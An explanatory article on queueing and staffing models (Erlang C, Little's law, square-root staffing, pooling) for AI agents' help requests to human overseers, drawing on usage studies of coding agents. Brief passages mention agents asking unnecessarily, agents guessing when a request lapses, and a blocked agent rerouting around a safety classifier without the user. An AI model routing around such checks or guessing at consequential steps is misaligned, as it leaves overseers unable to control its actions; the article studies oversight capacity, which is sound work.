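# Queueing, prioritization and expertise matching for AI agents' help requests to human overseers

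## Help requests, responders and the queue between them

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools, so it can run code, search records or send messages as well as produce text. Agents do much of their work unattended, but many stop at some point because they lack a fact, a permission or a decision. A help request is an agent's request to a human for the information, approval or decision it needs to finish its task. The person who answers is a responder, and responders who share a queue form a pool. When requests arrive faster than responders can take them up, some wait in the queue.

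Telephone exchanges, hospitals and call centres had to work out how many people to put on duty and whom to serve first long before AI agents existed. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, began with Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen telephone exchange who published the first paper on the subject in 1909. Most of it carries over to agents, because the same mathematics applies whether a caller or a computer program is waiting.

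### What agents ask for

Some requests are for clarification: they ask for information the instructions left out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of several agents sharing one human, gives the example of two coding agents that need the same person at once. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines the business day. The other is writing a checkout page and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Neither question is hard for someone who knows the business.

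Other requests are for approval. The agent has worked out the next step, such as emailing a customer or deleting files, and needs permission to take it. Requests for expert judgment demand more, because the responder has to know the field. A security engineer interviewed for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) described a solution from Claude, the company's AI model, as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a problem that only people with experience and judgment would have recognized.

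Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops when the user hasn't interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, each a stretch of work from start to stop, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), obtain missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval before an action (11%). These shares are approximate because Claude classified the reasons and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions. The approval figure probably understates all approvals, since Claude Code's default settings also require users to approve each action.

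Help requests differ in the work they require of a responder. A request for a missing password takes seconds to answer, but only a responder who has the password can answer it. A responder asked to choose between two designs may have to read both.

### How often agents stop, and how often people stop them

In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its pauses increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. This is some evidence that the agent asks when it is unsure, but it does not show that the questions were good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily.

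As users gain experience, they interrupt the agent more often, but they also more often let it run without manual approval. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. New users let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this share passed 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible for software, where a person can test the result, but less certain for fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

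The need for human input per agent has been falling. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed a human, up from about 10 six months earlier. In a later study, the company reported that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

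Some products are also designed to interrupt users less. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an automatic classifier to review an agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can often find a narrower or safer way to proceed without involving the user. About 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Some enterprise customers' controls had previously blocked roughly 40% of actions, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 7% counts chats rather than actions.

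A drop in interventions per session doesn't necessarily mean fewer per person, because people may run more sessions. When interventions fall from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, someone who runs more than about 1.6 times as many sessions handles more interventions than before.

### How one person comes to oversee several agents

People usually end up running several agents because one agent can work for some minutes without needing anything, and they use the time to start another. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at the same time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one at a time, and 28.6% ran five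 or more. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tool unusually well, so they are a poor guide to how the average office uses agents today, though they may be a better guide to how offices will use them in the future.

Anthropic is a similar case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and it calls human attention the bottleneck for agent output. A news report on the study, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), cites its finding that agents waiting on human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents, rather than to the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%.

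The 80% may well include agents that have finished their tasks and are idle until the next instruction, although they have asked for no help. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary from the standpoint of safety science, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may matter very little in itself. The harm comes from delaying a task, and this varies enormously between tasks.

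People need the queue because they cannot follow everything their agents do. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that, in engineering and research, a person would need 424 hours to read one week of agents' output, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Responders therefore depend heavily on agents to raise the right matters at manageable times. The timing is hard to get right even if every agent behaves sensibly. *Calm Agent* (2026), a paper on the design of agent interfaces, observes that requests that are reasonable individually may still arrive together.

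### Urgency, stakes and difficulty

Hochstein quotes an engineer from the Anthropic study who compares agents to small children. One child announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as another who has cut a finger and is bleeding. The engineer's complaint is that agents' requests do not distinguish trivial problems from serious ones. Three properties of a request should be kept separate here because they call for different responses.

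A request's urgency is how quickly the harm from leaving it unanswered grows. Suppose an agent ordering office supplies asks whether to use a two-dollar coupon that expires in ten minutes. The request is urgent because an answer is useless after the coupon expires, even though only two dollars are at stake.

Stakes are how much is lost if the request is answered wrongly or not at all. A request can have high stakes without being urgent, as when an agent asks permission to delete seven years of archived customer records and the deletion is due at the end of the month. Waiting until tomorrow does no harm, but a careless approval would permanently destroy the records.

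A request's difficulty is how much time and skill a good answer takes. An agent analyzing a small internal survey might ask which of two statistical methods to use. A statistician could need forty minutes to answer properly, even though nobody is in a hurry and little depends on the result.

A single label such as "high priority" hides these differences. If the coupon and the customer records both had that label, a responder working quickly through the list might give each the same ten seconds. *Calm Agent* recommends matching a request's prominence to how much a delay would matter, so that questions that can wait stay accessible without drawing attention and time-sensitive ones send a stronger signal. This addresses urgency, whereas stakes have more to do with how carefully someone should answer, and difficulty with who is able to.

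Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. The share among help requests could be higher, because agents may ask more often before irreversible actions, but a responder is still likely to see many minor questions for each one that could involve lasting damage.

### Blocked agents and agents with other work

How much a delay matters also depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. A blocked agent can do no more work until the answer comes, so every minute of delay adds a minute to its task. Both coding agents in the time zone and coupon example were blocked.

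Many agents can do other work while they wait for an answer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is choosing a supplier and does not know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. It can still extract the suppliers' prices and compute the full cost of each offer, since neither task depends on the missing fact. If that work takes ten minutes and the answer arrives within ten, the agent loses no time. It can also keep searching old orders for an answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. A blocked agent and a busy one may therefore submit identical questions, though a late answer would hold up the blocked agent much more. A responder cannot tell from the text of the question which agent is blocked.

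### Measuring the queue

The arrival rate is the number of requests that agents submit per hour. The service time is how long a responder takes to handle one request, from starting on it to sending the answer. Multiplying the two gives the offered load, which is the average number of responders that the requests keep busy. Utilization is the offered load divided by the number of responders in the pool, or the share of their time that is occupied. The wait is the time from when an agent submits a request to when a responder starts on it.

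For example, a pool of five responders who need six minutes per request on average can answer 50 requests an hour, or ten each. In a normal hour 40 requests arrive, as they would from 80 agents that each ask once every two hours. In a busy hour 48 arrive, the equivalent of adding only 16 agents.

| Quantity | Normal hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 40 requests per hour | 48 requests per hour |
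| Average service time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Offered load | 40 × 0.1 = 4 | 48 × 0.1 = 4.8 |
| Utilization with five responders | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 4.8 ÷ 5 = 96% |
| Spare capacity | 10 requests per hour | 2 requests per hour |

Even at 96% the pool can keep up on average, but requests still wait because they arrive at uneven intervals and do not all take six minutes. Several may arrive at once, or a few long ones may occupy most of the responders, and responders cannot use earlier idle time to handle requests that arrive later.

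Little's law connects the number of requests waiting with the length of the wait. John Little published a proof of it in 1961. In the form that matters here, it reads:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

Suppose a supervisor checks the queue at random moments during normal hours and finds an average of 2.2 requests that nobody has started on. At 40 requests an hour, the average wait is 2.2 ÷ 40 = 0.055 hours, or about 3.3 minutes. The supervisor can calculate this without timing any requests. With six minutes of service added, an agent on average gets its answer a little over nine minutes after asking.

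The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, any spread of service times and any order of service. It requires that the pool keeps up with its requests and that the averages cover a long enough period, so "a normal hour" here means sustained conditions rather than one particular hour. The law gives only the average wait, so 3.3 minutes could mean that every request waits about that long, or that most start immediately while a few wait for half an hour.

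Whoever runs such a pool has four decisions to make. The first is how many responders to have. A sixth would bring utilization in the busy hour back down to 80% but add another salary. The second is the order in which they answer requests, since one about deleting customer records and one about a two-dollar coupon may be waiting at the same time. The third is who answers each request, because a free responder may not know the subject. The fourth is whether the agent should ask at all. Wang and colleagues note that at OpenTable, the restaurant booking company, the thresholds at which customer-service agents hand a case to a person can change when staffing is tight.

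## How long requests wait and how many responders are needed

How long a request waits depends on how much spare time the responders have and how unevenly the work arrives. Both effects are easiest to see with a single responder.

### One responder

Suppose one person answers help requests, needs six minutes for each on average, and can therefore answer ten an hour. The standard model of such a queue, M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). It also assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which many requests are short and a few are long. Each M stands for "memoryless": the time a responder has already spent on a request gives no clue to how much longer it will take. The 1 is the number of responders. The average wait is

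average wait = average service time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

At five requests an hour the responder is busy half the time, and requests wait six minutes on average. At eight an hour they wait 24 minutes, at nine 54 minutes, and at nine and a half almost two hours. At ten an hour, which is exactly as many as the responder can answer, the formula gives no finite wait and the queue grows without limit.

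The wait rises so steeply because responders can only work off a backlog in the time that new requests leave free. Thirty minutes of extra work takes about two and a half hours to clear at 80% utilization and ten hours at 95%, and the backlog may well grow again in the meantime.

### Uneven service times and irregular arrivals

Service times may vary more or less than the exponential distribution allows. To see what this does, consider a request that has just arrived. It has to wait for the responder to finish the current request, if there is one, and then to answer everything already in the queue. Write W for the average wait, ρ for utilization and R for the average time left on a request in progress. The new request finds the responder busy with probability ρ, so the first part averages ρR. By Little's law the number already waiting is the arrival rate times W, and multiplying this by the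 service time gives ρW for the second part. Therefore

W = ρR + ρW, which gives W = ρR ÷ (1 − ρ)

If every request takes exactly six minutes, a request that arrives while the responder is busy finds the current one half finished on average, so R, the average time left on the current request, is three minutes. If instead nine requests in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42, the average is still six minutes, but the long requests fill 70% of the responder's working time. A new request is therefore likely to arrive during a long one, and R rises to 15 minutes.

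The usual measure of this unevenness is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance of the service times divided by the square of their average. Writing it as c² turns the equation into the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average service time

| Service times, averaging six minutes | c² | Time left on a request in progress | Average wait at 8 requests an hour |
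|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Exponential | 1 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Nine of 2 minutes for each one of 42 | 4 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

Help requests probably belong near the bottom of this table, because the same responder may supply a password in seconds and then spend half an hour comparing two designs. The wait could be several times longer than a manager would estimate from the average service time alone.

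Irregular arrivals have a similar effect. John Kingman's 1961 approximation replaces the 1 in the formula with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. For a Poisson process that value is 1, so the formula stays the same. If the gaps are as uneven as the service times in the last row, the wait at eight requests an hour rises from 60 to about 96 minutes. The approximation is most accurate at high utilization, and it still assumes that each gap is independent of the others.

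The average service time can also change. In the model in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), physicians can quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make their own, and their contract influences which they do. Responders may also check less carefully when the queue is long, which shortens the wait but makes their answers worse.

### Several responders: the Erlang C formula

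In 1917, Erlang worked out a formula for the wait when any number of responders serve one queue. Its other assumptions are the same as those of M/M/1. The running example applies the formula to five responders and 40 requests an hour.

Count the requests in the pool at any moment, including those that responders are working on. Over a long period, the count goes from none to one as often as it goes from one to none. It goes up at 40 an hour and down at ten an hour for each busy responder. The pool must therefore spend 40 ÷ 10 = 4 times as long with one request as with none. By the same reasoning it spends 40 ÷ 20 = 2 times as long with two as with one, and so on. Giving the empty pool a weight of 1, the weights for zero to five requests are

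1, 4, 8, 10.67, 10.67, 8.53

With five requests, all five responders are busy, so the weight for each additional request is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 times the one before. The weights for five or more requests then add up to 8.53 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 42.67. The weights for fewer than five add up to 34.33, so the total is 77. All five responders are busy 42.67 ÷ 77 = 55% of the time, and since requests arrive at random moments, 55% of them have to wait.

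In general, with a for the offered load and s for the number of responders, the share of requests that wait is

C = T ÷ (S + T), where S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)! and T = (aˢ/s!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

The average wait is this share divided by the pool's spare capacity. In the normal hour it is 0.554 ÷ (50 − 40) = 0.055 hours, or 3.3 minutes, which matches the supervisor's count of 2.2 waiting requests. In the busy hour, S is 57.9 and T is 530.8, so 90% of requests wait. With 20% more requests than in the normal hour, the average wait is eight times as long, at 0.902 ÷ (50 − 48) = 0.451 hours, or 27 minutes.

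| Responders | Requests per hour | Utilization | Share that wait | Average wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 80% | 55% | 3.3 minutes | 10% |
| 5 | 48 | 96% | 90% | 27 minutes | 65% |
| 6 | 40 | 67% | 28% | 51 seconds | 1% |
| 6 | 48 | 80% | 52% | 2.6 minutes | 7% |
| 7 | 48 | 69% | 28% | 46 seconds | 1% |

The last column assumes responders take requests in order of arrival. In the normal hour, 45% of requests start immediately and the rest wait six minutes on average, so few requests wait close to the mean of 3.3 minutes.

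No equally simple formula exists for several responders with other service-time distributions, but a common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²) ÷ 2. When c² is 4, the wait becomes about 8 minutes in the normal hour and more than an hour in the busy hour.

Whether a sixth responder is worth the salary depends on what waiting costs. In the normal hour, a sixth responder reduces the average number of waiting requests from 2.2 to 0.6, which saves about 1.6 hours of waiting for each hour worked. The hire pays off if delaying a request by an hour costs more than about 60% of a responder's hourly pay. In the busy hour, the number waiting falls from 21.6 to 2.1, and the break-even cost drops to about 5% of hourly pay.

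This calculation assigns the same cost to every hour of waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models cases that an AI passes to a single queue of human experts, instead has the cost of congestion rise faster as the queue grows. That seems realistic where long delays break service agreements or drive customers away, and it strengthens the case for spare capacity.

### The square-root staffing rule

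Keeping every pool at 80% utilization would be a poor rule, because large pools need proportionally less slack. If the offered load is 100, random arrivals make the number of requests in progress vary by about 10, the square root of 100. The square-root staffing rule sets spare capacity in proportion to this variation:

responders = a + β√a

The manager chooses β according to how much protection against waiting they want. Setting β = 0.5 gives 4 + 0.5 × √4 = 5 responders for a load of 4 and 100 + 0.5 × √100 = 105 for a load of 100.

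| Offered load | Responders at β = 0.5 | Utilization | Share that wait | Average wait with six-minute requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 55% | 3.3 minutes |
| 16 | 18 | 89% | 53% | 1.6 minutes |
| 100 | 105 | 95% | 52% | 37 seconds |

As the pool grows, the share of requests that wait hardly changes, but the waits get shorter. In the largest pool, about half of the requests find everyone busy, but a responder becomes free every few seconds. That pool runs well at 95% utilization, while a team of five at the same utilization would have waits of about 21 minutes.

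Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved the result behind the rule in 1981, although *On the steady-state probability of delay and large negative deviations* (2013) credits Erlang and Jagerman with earlier work on it. As the load grows with β fixed, the share of requests that wait approaches

1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below β, and φ(β) is the height of the normal curve at β. The limit is about 50% for β = 0.5, 22% for β = 1 and 3% for β = 2. Halfin and Whitt also showed that only this way of scaling the pool keeps the share of requests that wait strictly between zero and one. As the load grows, almost every request waits if spare capacity grows more slowly than the square root of the load, and almost none does if it grows faster.

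The rule comes from a result about infinitely large pools, but van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compared it with exact calculations and found that it was never off by more than one responder, even for very small loads. If a manager wants at most 30% of requests to wait in the busy hour, β must be about 0.83. The rule then gives 4.8 + 0.83 × 2.19 = 6.6 responders, which rounds up to seven. In the Erlang C table, 28% of requests wait with seven responders and 52% with six, so seven are needed.

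### When many agents get stuck together

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently of one another. This is doubtful for AI agents, because copies of one model working from the same ambiguous instruction may all stop at the same point. An expired password can also block every agent that relies on it.

Suppose the normal hour's 40 requests arrive in four bursts of ten, at random times. The load is still 4 and utilization 80%, but repeating the balance calculation with jumps of ten instead of one gives an average wait of 28 minutes, slightly longer than in the ordinary busy hour. The average wait is 14 minutes with bursts of five and almost six minutes with pairs. The pool would need nine responders to bring the average wait for bursts of ten back below 3.3 minutes.

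Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how many remote operators driverless cars need. In their model, a car that is unsure what to do simulates several possible futures and sends them all to operators at once. They showed that planning as if these requests arrived one at a time, at a higher rate, always leads to too few staff. For large batches, doubling the batch size doubles the number of operators needed, but doubling the number of calls for help less than doubles it. In their estimates, drivers in Los Angeles covered about 2.1 times as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but supporting them would have taken only about 1.8 times as many operators.

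The batches in that system are deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often agents get confused at the same time. A manager can check for such bursts by counting requests in many comparable hours. If agents ask independently, the variance of the counts should be close to their average. If they ask in bursts of ten, the variance should be about ten times the average. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that many studies of service systems find more variation than a Poisson process would produce, and they suggest replacing the square root in the staffing rule with the measured standard deviation of demand.

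If all ten agents have the same question, merging their requests may be a better remedy than adding staff. Software that recognized the duplicates could put the question to one responder and send the answer to all ten agents, reducing forty requests an hour to four.

### Blocked agents stop asking

Erlang C also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue becomes. But a blocked agent cannot submit another request until someone answers its first. The machine-repair model describes this situation. Its name comes from mechanics who maintain a fixed number of machines, where a broken machine cannot break down again until someone repairs it.

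In the running example, 80 agents each ask for help once every two hours of work. If they all stop working while they wait, the average wait with five responders is 1.7 minutes instead of 3.3. With 96 agents, it is 4.7 minutes instead of 27. The wait is shorter because stopped agents submit no requests. About eight of the 96 are stopped at any moment, so the pool receives 44 requests an hour instead of 48.

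The model also indicates how many agents a pool can support. Without any waiting, an agent works for 120 minutes and then needs six minutes of a responder's time, so five responders can serve at most 5 × 126 ÷ 6 = 105 agents. Adding more agents mainly lengthens the queue. With 150 agents, the responders are busy practically all the time and reach each agent once every three hours. The agent works for two of those hours and is served for six minutes, so it waits for 54 minutes. Erlang C can't estimate this wait, because 75 requests an hour would exceed the pool's capacity.

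Agents with other work to do keep producing requests while they wait. If some agents stop working while they wait and others don't, and their requests are otherwise independent, the true wait should lie between the two models' figures. The request rate may also depend on how the work is going. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team that generates help requests in proportion to the work its agents complete, and at a higher rate as technical debt (accumulated shortcuts in the code) builds up.

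The number of agents is therefore a staffing decision too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the example, pausing 16 of the 96 agents cuts the wait from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes without hiring anyone, but the paused agents do no work. Hospitals face a similar decision, and *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) uses the square-root approach to choose the numbers of nurses and beds together.

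### Requests that lapse

Some requests leave the queue unanswered, for example because a coupon expires or the agent finds the missing fact in an old order. The Erlang A model adds such departures to Erlang C by giving each request a random time limit, after which it leaves the queue if no responder has started on it.

If the limits on waiting time average 30 minutes in the busy hour, about 9.5% of requests lapse and the average time in the queue falls from 27 minutes to 2.9. So few lapses can shorten the queue this much because the responders were only just keeping up, and losing four or five requests an hour more than triples their spare capacity.

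Whether the pool is doing well depends on what happened to the lapsed requests, even though the wait looks good. An agent that found the answer itself saved everyone time, but one that guessed may have caused damage that queue statistics don't show.

An agent may also give up and ask again later, but Erlang A assumes that a lapsed request never returns. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models call centres for SNAP, the US food assistance program, where people who hang up may still need help and call back. For the same target, Erlang A gave staffing levels up to 84% lower than a model that included these repeat calls. Relying on Erlang A therefore requires first counting how many lapsed requests come back in another form.

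### Demand that changes during the day

The 27-minute wait is a long-run average, which a pool would reach only after many hours at 48 requests an hour. A single busy hour after a quiet one causes a much shorter wait. Demand that exceeds capacity, even briefly, is a bigger problem. If 60 requests arrive in an hour, the pool can answer at most 50, leaving at least ten. Even if arrivals then return to 40 an hour, clearing those ten takes about another hour, so requests submitted after the rush also wait.

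The simplest way to plan for changing demand is to apply Erlang C to each hour separately. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report that this works well when demand changes slowly and service times are short. Otherwise the load lags behind arrivals, because responders are still working on earlier requests. If arrivals jump from 40 to 48 an hour and each request takes six minutes, the load rises about 63% of the way from 4 to 4.8 in six minutes. If each request took 40 minutes, the load would take 40 minutes to rise 63% of the way to its new level. In a simulation where the arrival rate rose and fell in waves, staffing to the lagged load kept the share of requests that had to wait close to its target, while staffing to the current arrival rate did not.

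Forecasts are also uncertain, particularly for agents, whose numbers and behavior change quickly. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues suggest adding the variance of the forecast error to the load under the square root. With a forecast load of 100 and a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10, β = 0.5 gives 100 + 0.5 × √(100 + 10²), or about 107 responders instead of 105.

### Comparing the wait with the time left to undo an action

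How long a request can safely wait depends on the action it concerns. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) presents a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, in which some rules suspend an action and send it to a human operator. Besanson uses Erlang C to calculate the average wait for an operator and compares it with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer than the window, human oversight is only nominal. Besanson connects this to the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

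In Besanson's worked example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and refuses it if no decision comes. Besanson opposes approving orders automatically when time runs out, because the human check would then disappear exactly when operators were overloaded.

The running example passes his test in the normal hour, when the average wait of 3.3 minutes is well below ten, and fails it in the busy hour, when the average is 27 minutes. If the system refuses every request that no operator has started on within ten minutes, no request waits longer than that, but about 2% time out in the normal hour and 7% in the busy hour. The share that times out measures oversight better than the average wait does, because it counts the decisions that no human made.

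Two details of the framework need correcting before anyone uses it for staffing. Besanson defines the arrival rate per agent, but the formula needs the total for all agents, which is 40 requests an hour rather than half a request. He also warns that tightening the rule that triggers a request sends more cases to operators and lengthens the wait, yet he later recommends tightening it when the wait is too long. There he means that agents should ask earlier, which gives operators more time, but asking more often makes the wait longer.

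Besanson's other remedy is to give the agent's planner the rules in advance, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a human. He argues that when the queue is saturated, a planner that halves the requests can help more than additional operators. The arithmetic supports this, since cutting the busy hour's requests from 48 to 24 reduces the average wait with five responders to 16 seconds, and matching that wait at 48 requests would take eight responders.

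## What one shared pool gains and loses against separate teams

The five responders in the running example share one queue. They could instead each have a private queue, with every agent sending its requests to a fixed person. This is roughly what happens when employees oversee only the agents they started themselves. Pooling means combining such queues into one that all the responders share.

With private queues, each responder would receive eight requests in the normal hour. The formula for a single responder gives an average wait of 24 minutes, compared with 3.3 minutes in the shared queue. At the busy hour's rate, the average wait is 144 minutes with private queues and 27 minutes with the shared queue. Matching the 3.3-minute wait with private queues would take 12 responders instead of five.

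Responders are busy 80% of the time under either arrangement. With five independent private queues, about two thirds of the time at least one responder is idle while a request waits for a colleague. This never happens with a shared queue, because whoever becomes free takes the next request.

Private queues do even worse when the work is unevenly spread. If one responder's agents send 12 requests an hour and the responder can answer only ten, that queue grows without limit. If the other four responders get seven each, the total is still 40 an hour, so the average wait in the shared queue is still 3.3 minutes.

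Smith and Whitt (1981) fully proved the advantage of pooling in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, noting that many engineers had assumed the proof was trivial or already published. Their proof requires service times to follow the same distribution in all the queues, and they warned that pooling may otherwise do harm. The 3.3 minutes also depend on every responder being equally fast at every request, and on people working the same way whichever queue they draw on.

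### Mixing short and long requests

Suppose one responder handles quick approvals and another handles design questions. Pooling their queues reduces idle time, but a one-minute approval may now have to wait while both responders work on long design questions.

*To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers* (van Dijk and van der Sluis, 2008) showed with an example that this can outweigh the gain. One employee receives 50 one-minute calls an hour and the other receives five ten-minute calls, so each is busy 83% of the time.

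| Arrangement | Wait for short calls | Wait for long calls | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| One shared queue | 6.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Either employee takes the other's calls when idle | 3.7 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Only the long-call employee takes the other's calls when idle | 1.8 minutes | 25.2 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

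Pooling has two opposite effects here. For two employees with identical work, it multiplies the average wait by ρ ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ is utilization. In the example that is 0.45, a large saving. But the calls are not identical. If one type is k times as long as the other and k times as rare, mixing them multiplies the wait by approximately

(k + 1)² ÷ 4k

With k = 10 this is about 3, and the product of the two factors is 1.4, close to the increase in the table. By this approximation, pooling two employees always shortens the average wait if the long calls are at most five times as long as the short ones. If the ratio is higher, whether pooling shortens the wait depends on utilization.

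Larger teams suffer less from the mixing. In simulations at 90% utilization with k = 10, van Dijk and van der Sluis found that two separate teams of five had an average wait of 1.4 minutes, compared with 1.8 when pooled. With 20 people in each team, the two arrangements were equally good. *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988) instead measured efficiency by the number of servers needed to meet each type of work's delay target, and also found sharing efficient as long as service times do not differ too much.

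In theory, the harm from pooling has no upper limit. Mandelbaum and Reiman (1998), in *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, considered very rare, very long tasks. These tasks hold up all the other work in a pool, but not if a specialist handles only them. Mandelbaum and Reiman also showed that a pool can always do at least as well as separate queues if it can interrupt long tasks and choose which task comes next.

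The benefit of pooling help requests depends largely on how the separate queues divide the work. If each responder's agents ask the same mixture of short and long questions, pooling leaves the mixture in the queue unchanged. In the earlier example with occasional 42-minute requests, pooling cuts the average wait in the normal hour from 60 minutes to about eight. A team that divides its agents by project therefore has much to gain from pooling. A small team that has separated password requests from design reviews may do better to keep them apart.

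### How a shared queue changes behavior

People may also work at a different speed when they share a queue. The best-known field evidence comes from *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013), a working paper based on 231,081 patient visits to an emergency department in northern California.

Before August 2008, a nurse in the main area assigned a physician to a patient only when a bed became free. From then on, the nurse assigned the physician right after triage, the initial assessment of severity. Each physician also got six beds, two hallway gurneys and two nurses, and could see on a screen which patients in the waiting room were theirs. The area for minor cases kept its old system, so it served as a comparison.

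Stays in the main area became about 10% shorter relative to the comparison area, or 32 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* revises these estimates to 17% and 39 minutes. The wait to see a physician fell by only four minutes, so most of the time saved came after treatment had begun. There was no sign in the working paper that physicians had saved time by ordering fewer X-rays or admitting more patients to the hospital, and deaths in the department did not rise.

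Song and colleagues first attributed the improvement to less social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when a group shares the work. Physicians stopped receiving new patients two hours before the end of a shift, so under the old system they had a reason to slow down just before that cutoff. After the change, discharges just before the cutoff rose by only 0.05 patients an hour more than in the final two hours, which seems too little to explain a saving of half an hour per patient. In the published version, Song and colleagues instead emphasize that physicians with ownership of their patients and beds managed the flow more actively. One physician recalled having idle time under the old system but no way to bring in patients from the waiting room: "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much".

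The study is weaker evidence against pooling than its title suggests. The nurse assigned physicians in a fixed rotation both before and after the change, even when one was overloaded and another was free. The old system therefore lacked the main advantage of a pool, sending the next case to whoever is free. The hospital also changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of earlier assignment from the effect of dedicated beds and nurses.

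*Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time* compared working speed more directly, using video recordings and checkout data from a supermarket. It found that, at the same queue length, cashiers with their own queues were about 10.7% faster than those sharing one. When the effect of queue length was included, sharing a queue lengthened service times by 6.9%.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Humans Are Not Machines* (2018), Masha Shunko, Julie Niederhoff and Yaroslav Rosokha had each participant act as one of four cashiers while a computer simulated the other three. Participants moved sliders to match the prices of five groceries and then submitted the cart. In the online version, with 113 people on flat pay, the median service time was 15.6 seconds with separate queues and 18 seconds with a shared one. People also worked more slowly when they could not see how long the queue was, though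 paying them for speed could cancel or reverse this effect.

*Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two attempts to repeat the online result, each with about 250 people. The medians for separate and shared queues were 21.7 and 21.9 seconds in one attempt, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants in both attempts were slower than those in the original, which probably made the queues longer, so the conditions weren't quite the same. Still, the original result now looks fragile. Song, Armony and Roels (2024) did replicate the disadvantage of shared queues in two online experiments about healthcare, designed to test whether ownership and awareness of queue length cause it.

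Even if the slowdown is real, it need not cancel the gain from pooling. Applying the reported slowdowns to the running example, with Erlang C, gives these waits:

| Arrangement | Average service time | Wait in the normal hour | Wait in the busy hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private queues | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 144 minutes |
| Shared queue, no slowdown | 6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Shared queue, 7% slower, as in the supermarket | 6.4 minutes | 5.9 minutes | Grows without limit |
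| Shared queue, 15% slower, as in the original experiment | 6.9 minutes | 14 minutes | Grows without limit |

In the normal hour, the shared queue is faster in every case. In the busy hour, the pool cannot keep up if responders slow down by more than about 4%. People might speed up again before the queue got very long, but a manager shouldn't count on pooling to be enough when a team has almost no spare capacity.

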